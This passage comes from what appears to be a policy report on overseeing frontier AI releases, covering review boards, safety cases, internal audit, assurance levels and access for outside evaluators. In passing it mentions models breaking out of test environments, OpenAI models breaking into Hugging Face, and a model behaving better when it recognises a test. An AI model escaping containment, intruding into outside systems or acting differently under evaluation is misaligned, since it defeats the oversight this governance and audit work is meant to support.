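2. First supporting claim: The model refuses dangerous requests, even from people who try to trick it. The evidence is how much time and skill expert testers needed to get a harmful answer.
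3. Second supporting claim: When a refusal fails, monitoring catches the user before the user has learned enough to do harm. The evidence is the share of planted dangerous conversations that the monitors caught, and how quickly staff acted.
4. Assumptions: The testers were at least as skilled as a real attacker, and nobody outside the company can obtain the model itself and remove its safeguards.

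The board's job is to look for the weakest part of the argument. If the company trained the refusals and the monitors on the same examples, one clever phrasing might get past both, and the second layer would add much less protection than it seems to. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the evidence for the first supporting claim may not hold after release. The board could reject the case on either ground without running any tests itself.

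OpenAI already requires some of this material. Its safeguards report must identify the ways a model could cause severe harm, match each to particular safeguards, and describe how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. These conditions are especially useful to a board, which can make them triggers for a new review.

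But the staff who write a safety case usually expect the system to be safe, and they may look for evidence that agrees with them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the British inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The manufacturer had left about 40 per cent of the hazards it identified "open" when it handed over its work, and an independent adviser still signed off on the case.

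A board can guard against this by asking a second group of staff, or outside experts, to write the best argument that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's advisory group may seek independent opinions, but does not have to. For the most capable models, the board should always receive the opposing argument at the same meeting as the safety case. It should also refuse to vote while a serious hazard is unanswered and no one is responsible for it.

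### Voting, the power to block, and appeal

Under the Common Rule, a board can vote only when a majority of its members are present, including at least one non-scientist, and a study needs the approval of a majority of those present. The sample requirement in the previous section set a quorum of five out of seven, so three people could approve the release of a frontier model if approval needed only a majority of those present. Requiring four votes, a majority of the whole board, would prevent that. A tie should count as a refusal. The chair should have only one vote, because if the chair can settle disagreements alone, as OpenAI's can, the other members are only advisers.

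Under the Common Rule, university officials may stop a study that the review board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has rejected. An AI developer could adopt the same rule. Its chief executive could still cancel or delay any model for any reason, but could not release one that the board had refused.

The main argument for an advisory board is accountability. Directors and shareholders hold the chief executive responsible for the company, including the costs of a long delay, while reviewers answer for neither revenue nor the company's survival. Reviewers with a veto might refuse anything uncertain, since people would blame them for a disaster but rarely for a useful product that came out late. A refusal can also do harm if the new model fixes dangerous flaws in the one people already use.

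These reasons support providing an appeal, but they don't require giving the chief executive the last word. The chief executive could take a refusal to the committee of independent directors, which would read the safety case and the review board's reasons and decide in writing within a fixed period. Any new evidence would go back to the review board first, so that management could not win by saving its best material for the appeal. The model would stay unreleased until the directors decided. They would have to take public responsibility for overruling their own experts, which should make them reluctant to do so for weak reasons. At OpenAI, these directors might also sit on the company's board, so the dispute over overlapping boards would arise again.

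A written veto also has to be enforced in practice. Engineers could set up the release system to block customer access to a new model until the board's secretary records the board's approval of that exact version. An executive who wanted to bypass the board would then have to order someone to disable the control, which would leave a trace for internal audit to find.

### Records that show disagreement

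Minutes are most useful to an outsider when they record disagreements. The Common Rule requires minutes to include the number of votes for, against and abstaining, the reasons for any refusal or required change, and a summary of the disputed issues and how the board resolved them. Institutions must keep these records for at least three years.

OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with some limits for very sensitive material. Staff who know the model may then notice if a summary has left something out. The record of a refusal should also state what the model would have to do to pass. If OpenAI wrote down these conditions when it held back GPT-6.1, an auditor could compare them with the results for GPT-6.2 to see whether the company applied the same standard.

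### Protecting dissent: what happened at Boeing

A board with all the right powers can still approve a dangerous product if its members are afraid to object. Boeing is a well-documented example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking because it could never hire enough specialists to do it all. Flying became very safe under this system, so delegation can work.

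Until 2009, the FAA appointed the Boeing employees who did this work, and they dealt directly with the agency. That year, the FAA delegated its authority to a unit inside Boeing. The company selected the unit's employees, who represented the regulator but reported to Boeing managers with deadlines to meet.

During this period Boeing developed the 737 MAX, which had new software that could automatically push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

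A 2020 investigation by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had described the result as "catastrophic". Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. It also obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The company therefore had a warning two years before the first crash, although the survey doesn't prove that pressure caused any particular mistake.

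Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees can speak to it directly. The law also bars managers from interfering with their work and allows the FAA to fine the company if they do. An expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish someone through salary decisions or by ranking them higher on the furlough list.

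Reviewers at an AI developer are in a weaker position than Boeing's were, because no federal regulator appoints them or waits for their findings. They do have some protection, since any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the company's framework, and Anthropic's 2024 policy set up an anonymous channel, with a route to the directors for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and forbids retaliation against staff who assess critical risks and report a serious danger to the authorities.

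These channels are mostly for people who have already decided to complain. A reviewer who votes no at an ordinary meeting needs protection from less obvious penalties, such as a smaller bonus or a stalled promotion. The independent directors, or a manager with no product to launch, should set reviewers' pay and assess their work. Members should also be able to send a written dissent directly to the directors without asking the chair, and the directors should meet the reviewers regularly without management in the room. A year or two later, someone should check what happened to the people who voted no.

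## Adding an internal audit function

A review board looks at one model at a time. Somebody also has to check, across many releases, whether the board received the right evidence and whether staff carried out its decisions. In other industries, internal audit does this job.

### The three lines model

Many companies divide risk management into three roles, or "lines": teams that own a risk, teams that oversee it, and internal audit, which checks both. The usual reference is the *Three Lines Model*, a position paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The IIA last updated it in September 2024.

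One risk is that a model breaks out of its test environment, as happened at several developers in 2026. The engineers who run the tests are responsible for this risk, so they have to build an environment that contains the model. A security team oversees the risk by setting rules for test environments, monitoring them and challenging engineers who skip precautions. Internal auditors check whether the environment contains the model and whether the security team follows up on alerts. They run neither the tests nor the security team, and they report to the directors.

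*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied an earlier version of the model to AI companies, where it is often unclear who is responsible for managing a risk. Applying the model can reveal gaps in responsibility. For example, if the engineers and the security team each assume that the other is monitoring an AI system's internet traffic, nobody monitors it. A company that has to name an owner and an overseer for each risk is more likely to notice such a gap.

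### Why a review board is not internal audit

A review board belongs with the teams that oversee risk, because it takes part in the decision to release a model. The IIA considers such roles "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. That would apply even if independent directors appointed the review board's members and the chief executive could not overrule its refusal.

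Internal auditors are supposed to stay out of management's decisions, and they should not vouch for any activity they run or recently ran. If the review board also did the auditing, its members would have to tell the directors when they themselves had approved a model on weak evidence.

The review board judges whether a particular model is safe enough to release, while an internal auditor judges whether the company has a reliable way of finding that out. The auditor may conclude that the process failed even though the model turned out to be harmless, or that it worked even though the auditor would have voted differently on the release.

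### Designing the function

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main choices a developer would face. The first is what to audit, and the paper distinguishes between the model, the systems around it, and how people make decisions about it. Findings about these go out of date at different speeds, which affects how often auditors should return.

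| What auditors examine | A typical question | How fast findings go out of date | How often to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the company's tests reveal how good the model is at hacking? | Quickly, as models change and people find new ways round safeguards | Up to every three or six months when the risk is high or after a serious incident |
| The systems around it | Would monitoring catch a customer misusing the model? | More slowly | Yearly for stable controls, with automated checks on fast-changing ones |
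| Decisions about it | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Yearly |

Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and disrupt engineers least, but they may not be enough on their own. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax as a warning. It had documented its risks and its incident-handling procedures, but it left known security flaws unpatched, and hackers exploited them in 2017.

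The audit plan also needs regular revision. The IIA's standards require companies to reassess the risks behind it at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter. AI developers should follow the guidance because their risks can change within months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Revising the plan mainly takes up the chief auditor's time, whereas each extra audit takes safety staff away from their own work. If an unexpected risk emerges, auditors can carry out a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

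A developer must also choose who does the auditing. Its own employees know the systems and can examine secret material without taking it out of the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it would need access to very sensitive information and may hope to sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists when needed. Companies can also change the arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

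The chief auditor should report primarily to the directors or their audit committee. The IIA also allows the chief auditor to report to a senior manager on administrative matters. At an AI developer, that manager should not be someone who decides on releases.

Access to information largely determines what an audit can prove. An auditor can use policies, minutes and written procedures to judge whether a control is well designed, but needs interviews, incident records, system logs and sometimes the model itself to find out whether it works. A developer can limit the security risk by having auditors examine the most sensitive material on monitored computers with no outside connection and no way to copy files. If it still withholds something important, the auditors should give only "limited assurance", a weaker form of conclusion, and explain what they could not check.

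### One audit, from plan to correction

Suppose an imaginary developer has adopted the sample requirement for release reviews given earlier. (The details and numbers that follow are invented.)

The chief auditor begins by ranking the company's risks by likelihood and severity. One of the worst is that a criminal could use a model to carry out a major cyberattack. Several controls are meant to prevent this, including tests for hacking ability, filters on the model's answers, monitoring of customers and the release decision. The chief auditor proposes which controls to audit and when, and the directors approve the plan. This audit covers six months of release decisions.

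The auditors first compile a list of releases from the server logs and find nine. The review board's secretary has an approval on file for each one, and the records show that enough members were present and the evidence was delivered on time.

Next, the auditors repeat one of the company's own checks. Each approval identifies the version of the model that staff tested. The auditors compute a digital fingerprint of that version's file, which is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. They compare it with the fingerprint of the version customers received. Eight of the nine pairs match. An outside specialist then reruns a safety test on the mismatched release. The board had read that the model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests, but the released version refuses only 90 per cent.

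The auditors tell the review board that day, because it may want to withdraw the model. They do not make that decision themselves.

The auditors then interview the engineers, who say they retrained the model briefly after the vote to fix a fault with long documents. The engineers thought the change was too small to mention, and their manager wanted to keep the launch date. One engineer adds that the same thing happened twice the year before. The auditors had no reason to look at those releases, which fell outside the audit period.

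The auditors grade the finding "high" because the change weakened a safeguard against severe harm and nothing in the process would have caught it. If the rerun had given the same result as the original test, "medium" might have been fair.

The auditors' report goes to management and the directors. It describes the problem and its consequences, and recommends making the release system block any file whose fingerprint differs from the approved one. Management adds its response, a deadline and the name of the person responsible. The head of engineering may object to the grade, and the directors can read the objection alongside it.

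Two months later, management says it has fixed the problem. The auditors try to release an altered file in a test copy of the system and confirm that the system blocks it. They also check the next few real releases before closing the finding. A new paragraph in the company's policy would not be enough, because the engineers had overlooked the old policy too.

### What internal auditors can see

Outside evaluators have had much narrower access than internal auditors would expect. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe the first two times they worked inside a frontier developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had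 broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly examine relevant data about the infrastructure.

OpenAI announced a broader programme in November 2026, with assessors from four organisations, but it also has limits. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

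Internal auditors with proper access could read engineers' messages about a launch date, interview anyone without asking permission, and return months later to see what had changed. In the imaginary audit, an outsider might have found the mismatched file but would have been less likely to hear about the two earlier cases. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) suggests that internal audit could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. All this depends on the developer granting access, and a company that withholds information from outsiders may also withhold it from its own auditors.

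### Why internal auditors are only partly independent

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off between outside auditors, who may lack critical information, and internal auditors, who may have conflicts of interest. Established safeguards against the main conflicts each solve only part of the problem.

Auditors work for the company they criticise, so management might try to get rid of them. The usual protection is for the directors to hire and fire the chief auditor, approve the audit plan and its resources, and meet the chief auditor without management. This helps only if the directors want to hear bad news. At OpenAI, most of the directors who oversee safety also sit on the company's board. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally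 be able to elect and remove a majority of the directors after the company lists its shares, and its five trustees have no financial stake. Anthropic's directors may therefore be more willing to listen to an auditor, although they also have duties to the company.

Pay creates a conflict of interest for auditors, as it does for review board members. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to have no incentives tied to developing or releasing models, but someone who transfers from another team may already own shares. Media reports suggest that Anthropic could be worth up to $2 trillion when it goes public, and at that value even a small holding might be worth many times an auditor's salary. An auditor without shares still depends on the company doing well enough to keep paying them.

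An auditor may also have to check their own past work. A cooling-off period, during which new auditors don't audit anything they recently helped build or run, deals with the most obvious cases. But the field is so small that many of the best candidates will come from the teams that most need auditing. A developer could bring in outside specialists for those audits.

Culture is the hardest problem, because colleagues can come to share assumptions without noticing. If everyone at a company believes it is more careful than its rivals, its auditors may be slow to see carelessness. Outside specialists can also help with this, although the company chooses and pays them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* acknowledges that senior management can capture the function and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice.

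### Which developers have one

Public evidence on internal audit at AI developers is thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on their use of internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent. It says its framework is subject to "independent internal audit", but it is unclear whether the auditors would assess the risks and controls or only check that staff followed procedure. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25 per cent for promising internal audits of compliance. Anthropic also scored 25 per cent, for internal compliance reviews and independent checks on its risk assessments, but it did not specify an internal audit function. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10 per cent. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

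These scores measure what companies had promised by 2025, and a company may do more than it promises. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Amazon, Meta and others that scored zero probably have auditors who examine their accounts and computer security. There is no clear public evidence that internal auditors at any of the twelve have examined a decision to release a model.

The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories a reason to add an internal audit function. They must make someone responsible for assessing how well the company manages the most serious risks, and the results must reach the directors or an equivalent body. The person responsible does not have to be an internal auditor.

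The White House Accord goes a little further with its internal teams, which are to check controls and make sure the company fixes any faults. A team that tracks whether engineers have corrected a fault could count as internal audit in the IIA's sense, but if the team designs the correction itself, someone else will have to audit that correction.

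## Carrying out a third-party audit of the review process

The White House Accord also calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator. "Audit" can mean at least three different jobs that this outsider might do, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the other two.

### Testing, compliance and adequacy

In a hypothetical example, a developer's safety framework promises that staff will give every new model an exam on biological weapons before release and add filters to any model that scores above 60 per cent. A tester finds out how much the model can actually help an attacker. A compliance reviewer checks whether staff gave the exam before release and added the filters if the model scored above 60 per cent. Someone judging adequacy considers whether 60 per cent is a sensible threshold, whether the exam covers what an attacker needs to know, and whether the filters would stop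 an attacker.

The answers can conflict. If a model scores 58, a company can release it without filters and comply fully, even if a skilled tester later gets dangerous help from it. Another company might hold the exam two days late, which is a clear breach, but do no harm because its model knows very little biology.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates compliance reviews from adequacy reviews in this way. It uses "review" rather than "audit" because audits tend to be more formal and to give a higher level of assurance.

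Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do all three jobs and to audit the whole company. Otherwise, an auditor's findings may be accurate for the model they examined but not for the company. A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor may see only the safest. Staff may change the filters or give the model new tools after the auditor leaves. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when it carries out a long task with access to other software. A company may also protect its public product well but keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, on poorly defended servers. A thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

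Current practice falls far short of this. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, has published initial best practices for third-party assessment. Brundage and colleagues welcome these as an early step, but found that, as of December 2025, most third-party assessments focused on what models can do and few examined how a company makes decisions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

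Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can give. The level measures the strength of the audit, so auditors could conclude with high confidence, in an AAL-3 audit, that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and see some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, practice that departs from the documents, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
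| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months. Auditors get partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of good test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years. Auditors get full access to every model and may examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
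| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records and make unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ most in how far auditors have to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors take its statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. For example, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. But they still assume that nobody is deceiving them. AAL-4 draws on arms control verification, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it may one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

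The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for a review board. An AAL-1 auditor can read the board's rules and some of its records, but cannot tell whether staff follow the rules. Confirming that a particular release went through the board requires at least AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as leading if, in the past year, it produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

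When they published in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

Much of what is missing is technical. To show that a company has no hidden training runs, an auditor must account for how the company used its computing power, which is still hard to do well. Auditors would also benefit from sealed computing environments, where they could test a model without learning the company's secrets or being watched by the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Other obstacles are organisational. An AAL-3 auditor could interview anyone relevant, which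 is more access than OpenAI has allowed Apollo Research.

### A compliance review, step by step

A company that wants a compliance review must first choose a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm, and none is strong in everything. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience with compliance work and protecting confidential information, but little knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but as of May 2025 they had never done a compliance review. Law firms are good at interviewing, and legal privilege may protect what they find. That could make staff more candid, but it could also help a company keep bad findings private.

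Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluator or with specialists in particular risks. One firm should probably lead the audit and hire the other, because shared responsibility can leave nobody accountable.

Next, the reviewer needs criteria. The simplest option is to use the safety framework as written, but the reviewer then has to interpret its vague passages. The reviewer can instead turn each promise into a control that staff have either carried out or not, like the items in the sample requirement for release reviews. The reviewer can also score how mature each process is, from improvised to well established. Scores suit promises that are a matter of degree, such as training staff to report problems. For release decisions, controls are better because a second reviewer can repeat the check and should get the same answer.

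The evidence comes in four kinds:

1. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and published policies, shows how the company intends to govern itself.
2. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports, shows how it has turned those intentions into procedures.
3. Operational evidence, including staff interviews, shows whether people follow the procedures.
4. Technical evidence comes from the models, code and monitoring systems themselves.

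The cheapest kind of review, which uses only structural evidence such as written policies, would miss a lot. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer who read only the company's policies would very likely have missed it too, though one who examined the classifiers' logs would have had a better chance of finding it.

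The reviewer then records a result for each control. When the evidence is insufficient to decide, the report should list the control separately so that readers don't count it as a pass. Certification bodies in other industries commonly grade nonconformities as major or minor. A signature that arrived a day late might be minor, while a release that never reached the review board would be major.

The company also has to decide what to disclose. In the least demanding option Homewood and colleagues describe, it publicly acknowledges that a review took place. The public learns almost nothing from this, since the company may have failed the review. In the second, more ambitious option, the company publishes the overall result and privately gives a summary to important outsiders, such as governments. In the third and most thorough, it publishes the summary and shares the detailed results privately.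 Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for the second and third options.

### Sampling 200 release decisions

An auditor rarely has time to read every file. Suppose a company made 200 release decisions in a year, counting updates and internal releases, and ten of them skipped the review board. The auditor picks 30 of the 200 decisions at random.

The chance that the first pick is a properly reviewed release is 190 out of 200. If it is, 189 of the remaining 199 are properly reviewed, and so on through all 30 picks. Multiplying the fractions gives the chance of missing every skipped review:

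190/200 × 189/199 × ... × 161/171 ≈ 0.19

The reviewer therefore has about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is a good result for reading 15 per cent of the files, because one case is enough to prove that a release can get past the board. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take a sample of 51 files.

Rare failures are much harder to catch. If only two of the 200 releases had skipped review, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them only 28 per cent of the time. A clean sample doesn't rule out more common failures either, since about one sample in 18 would miss them all even if 17 releases had skipped review. It makes sense to check every release of the most capable models and sample only the rest.

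These figures hold only if the reviewer draws from the full 200. If the company supplies a list of 190 that omits the ten skipped releases, the reviewer will find none of them, even after reading all 190 files. If the list omits eight of the ten, a sample of 30 has a 29 per cent chance of including at least one of the remaining two, but the reviewer will still believe the chance was 81 per cent.

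An audit sample can miss releases that skipped review even if nobody at the company is dishonest. The easiest list for a company to produce is the review board's own register, which omits any release that never went to the board. Drawing a larger sample from the register doesn't help, because those releases can't be selected.

As in the imaginary internal audit, the reviewer should start from server logs, and can add customer bills and records of computing use. They can then test the company's list by picking 20 models running on the servers and checking whether each is on the list. If even one is missing, they shouldn't rely on the list.

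A company could also tamper with some of these records to hide a model. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose comparing public documents with private ones, protecting employees who report omissions, and paying rewards for such reports. They also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may. At AAL-2, auditors still could not rule out a deliberately hidden model, so their report should state where the list of releases came from.

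### Cost, security and weak criteria

Homewood and colleagues point out that, besides the fee, a review takes up the time of managers, lawyers and safety staff, and that some of this work is the same however narrow the review, which is hard on small developers. A company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by doing its own compliance check first. A million dollars matters little to the largest developers, but their safety staff have limited time.

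Reviewers are short of time as well. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six outside researchers the same access as employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread. He is probably right about the company as a whole, but six people could check a year of release decisions thoroughly, as long as they did not present the result as a verdict on the rest of the company.

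Security is a more serious worry. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. METR, which evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers and logging every file they open. The risk also depends on the kind of review. Someone checking release decisions needs dates, version numbers and meeting minutes, but never a copy of the model's weights, which a thief would most want.

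The strongest objection to a third-party audit is that many frameworks are too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's policy that says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. The company complies whether or not it asks an expert. OpenAI's first framework called its own risk thresholds "speculative". A review against such criteria could become a box-ticking exercise, and companies that had promised less would pass more easily.

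Homewood and colleagues would have companies replace optional wording with conditions, so that a given test result always triggers a consultation. They would also require reviewers to list any promise too vague to check. This could work fairly well if the list were public, since a company would have to explain why the same vague sentence was still there a year later. It would not help with a promise that is precise but too weak, which only an adequacy review or a minimum standard written by someone else can address.

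Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or expect nothing to change. Lawyers may worry that a written finding will later serve as proof that the company knew about a danger. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help with the fear of retaliation. But employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they had not reported to senior management.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

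METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public examples of outsiders checking a developer's reasoning. They come closest to adequacy reviews, because METR judges whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about risk.

The series began in October 2025 with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare what the public would read with the full argument. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

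In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the version of 11 February and then a second version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the second version. It thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve some parts (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

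The sharpest disagreement came in May, over Anthropic's February risk report. The report had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

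METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had seen only the report. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had shown that the model could not do research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any of them. The second reason is weaker, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. A reviewer limited to "agree" or "disagree" would have had to answer "agree", which would have hidden the faults in the survey. METR also wrote an updated review because it expected changes to the public report, and recommended larger surveys with finer answer options.

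Anthropic's policy does not guarantee reviews like these for every report. It commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public external review, as thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* noted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so when the report came out, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections anyway, publishing its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. thezvi summarised METR's position in October as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

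METR also published a separate study of the pace of Anthropic's research on 5 November. This time it had analysed internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The data included test scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after publication, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold, but there is no public evidence that METR's work led it to that conclusion.

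Readers cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Earlier in the year, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together and reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

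## Agreeing what outside evaluators may see and publish

METR was able to tell the public in May that Anthropic's survey was weak evidence. An evaluator with a different agreement might have had to keep that opinion private. Outside evaluators usually work at a developer by invitation, so they can see and publish only what the developer allows. The two sides will find it easier to settle the rules before anyone has found something embarrassing. An agreement needs to cover at least nine things:

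1. Scope: which models, training runs or safety claims the evaluator examines, and whether it can follow a problem beyond them.
2. Systems: which models, records and tools the evaluator can use directly, and which it sees only as extracts that the developer has prepared.
3. Staff contact: whom the evaluator can talk to, and whether the developer learns who told it what.
4. Selection: who chooses the organisation, and whether the developer can turn down individual members of its team.
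5. Duration: how long the team stays, and whether it can come back to check a correction.
6. Redaction: what the developer can remove from a report, and who decides whether a passage qualifies.
7. Publication: whether the evaluator needs permission to publish, and how long the developer can spend reading a draft.
8. Disputes: who decides when the two sides disagree.
9. Later employment: how soon an evaluator can take a job with the developer.

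Generous terms on one of these questions can be of little use without generous terms on the others. For example, an evaluator who is free to publish anything may have nothing useful to report if the developer chose every document the evaluator read.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had no standard agreement to copy in the summer of 2026, when it let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate how its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR has a policy of taking no payment from AI companies, so its two investigators should not have depended on OpenAI for a fee, but they still needed OpenAI to invite them back, which gives an investigator some reason to be tactful.

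The three-person team could not read all the records in six days, so it handed much of the reading to AI agents. The team acknowledged in its report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

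The investigation is therefore better evidence for the problems it found than for the absence of others. A person can check an event that an agent flagged against the original record, but nobody will look for an event that the agent missed. Future agreements could give investigators enough time to read a random sample of the records themselves and publish how often the agents got them wrong.

### The agreements of October and November

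On 12 September, after the incident became public, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI and promised them "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open.

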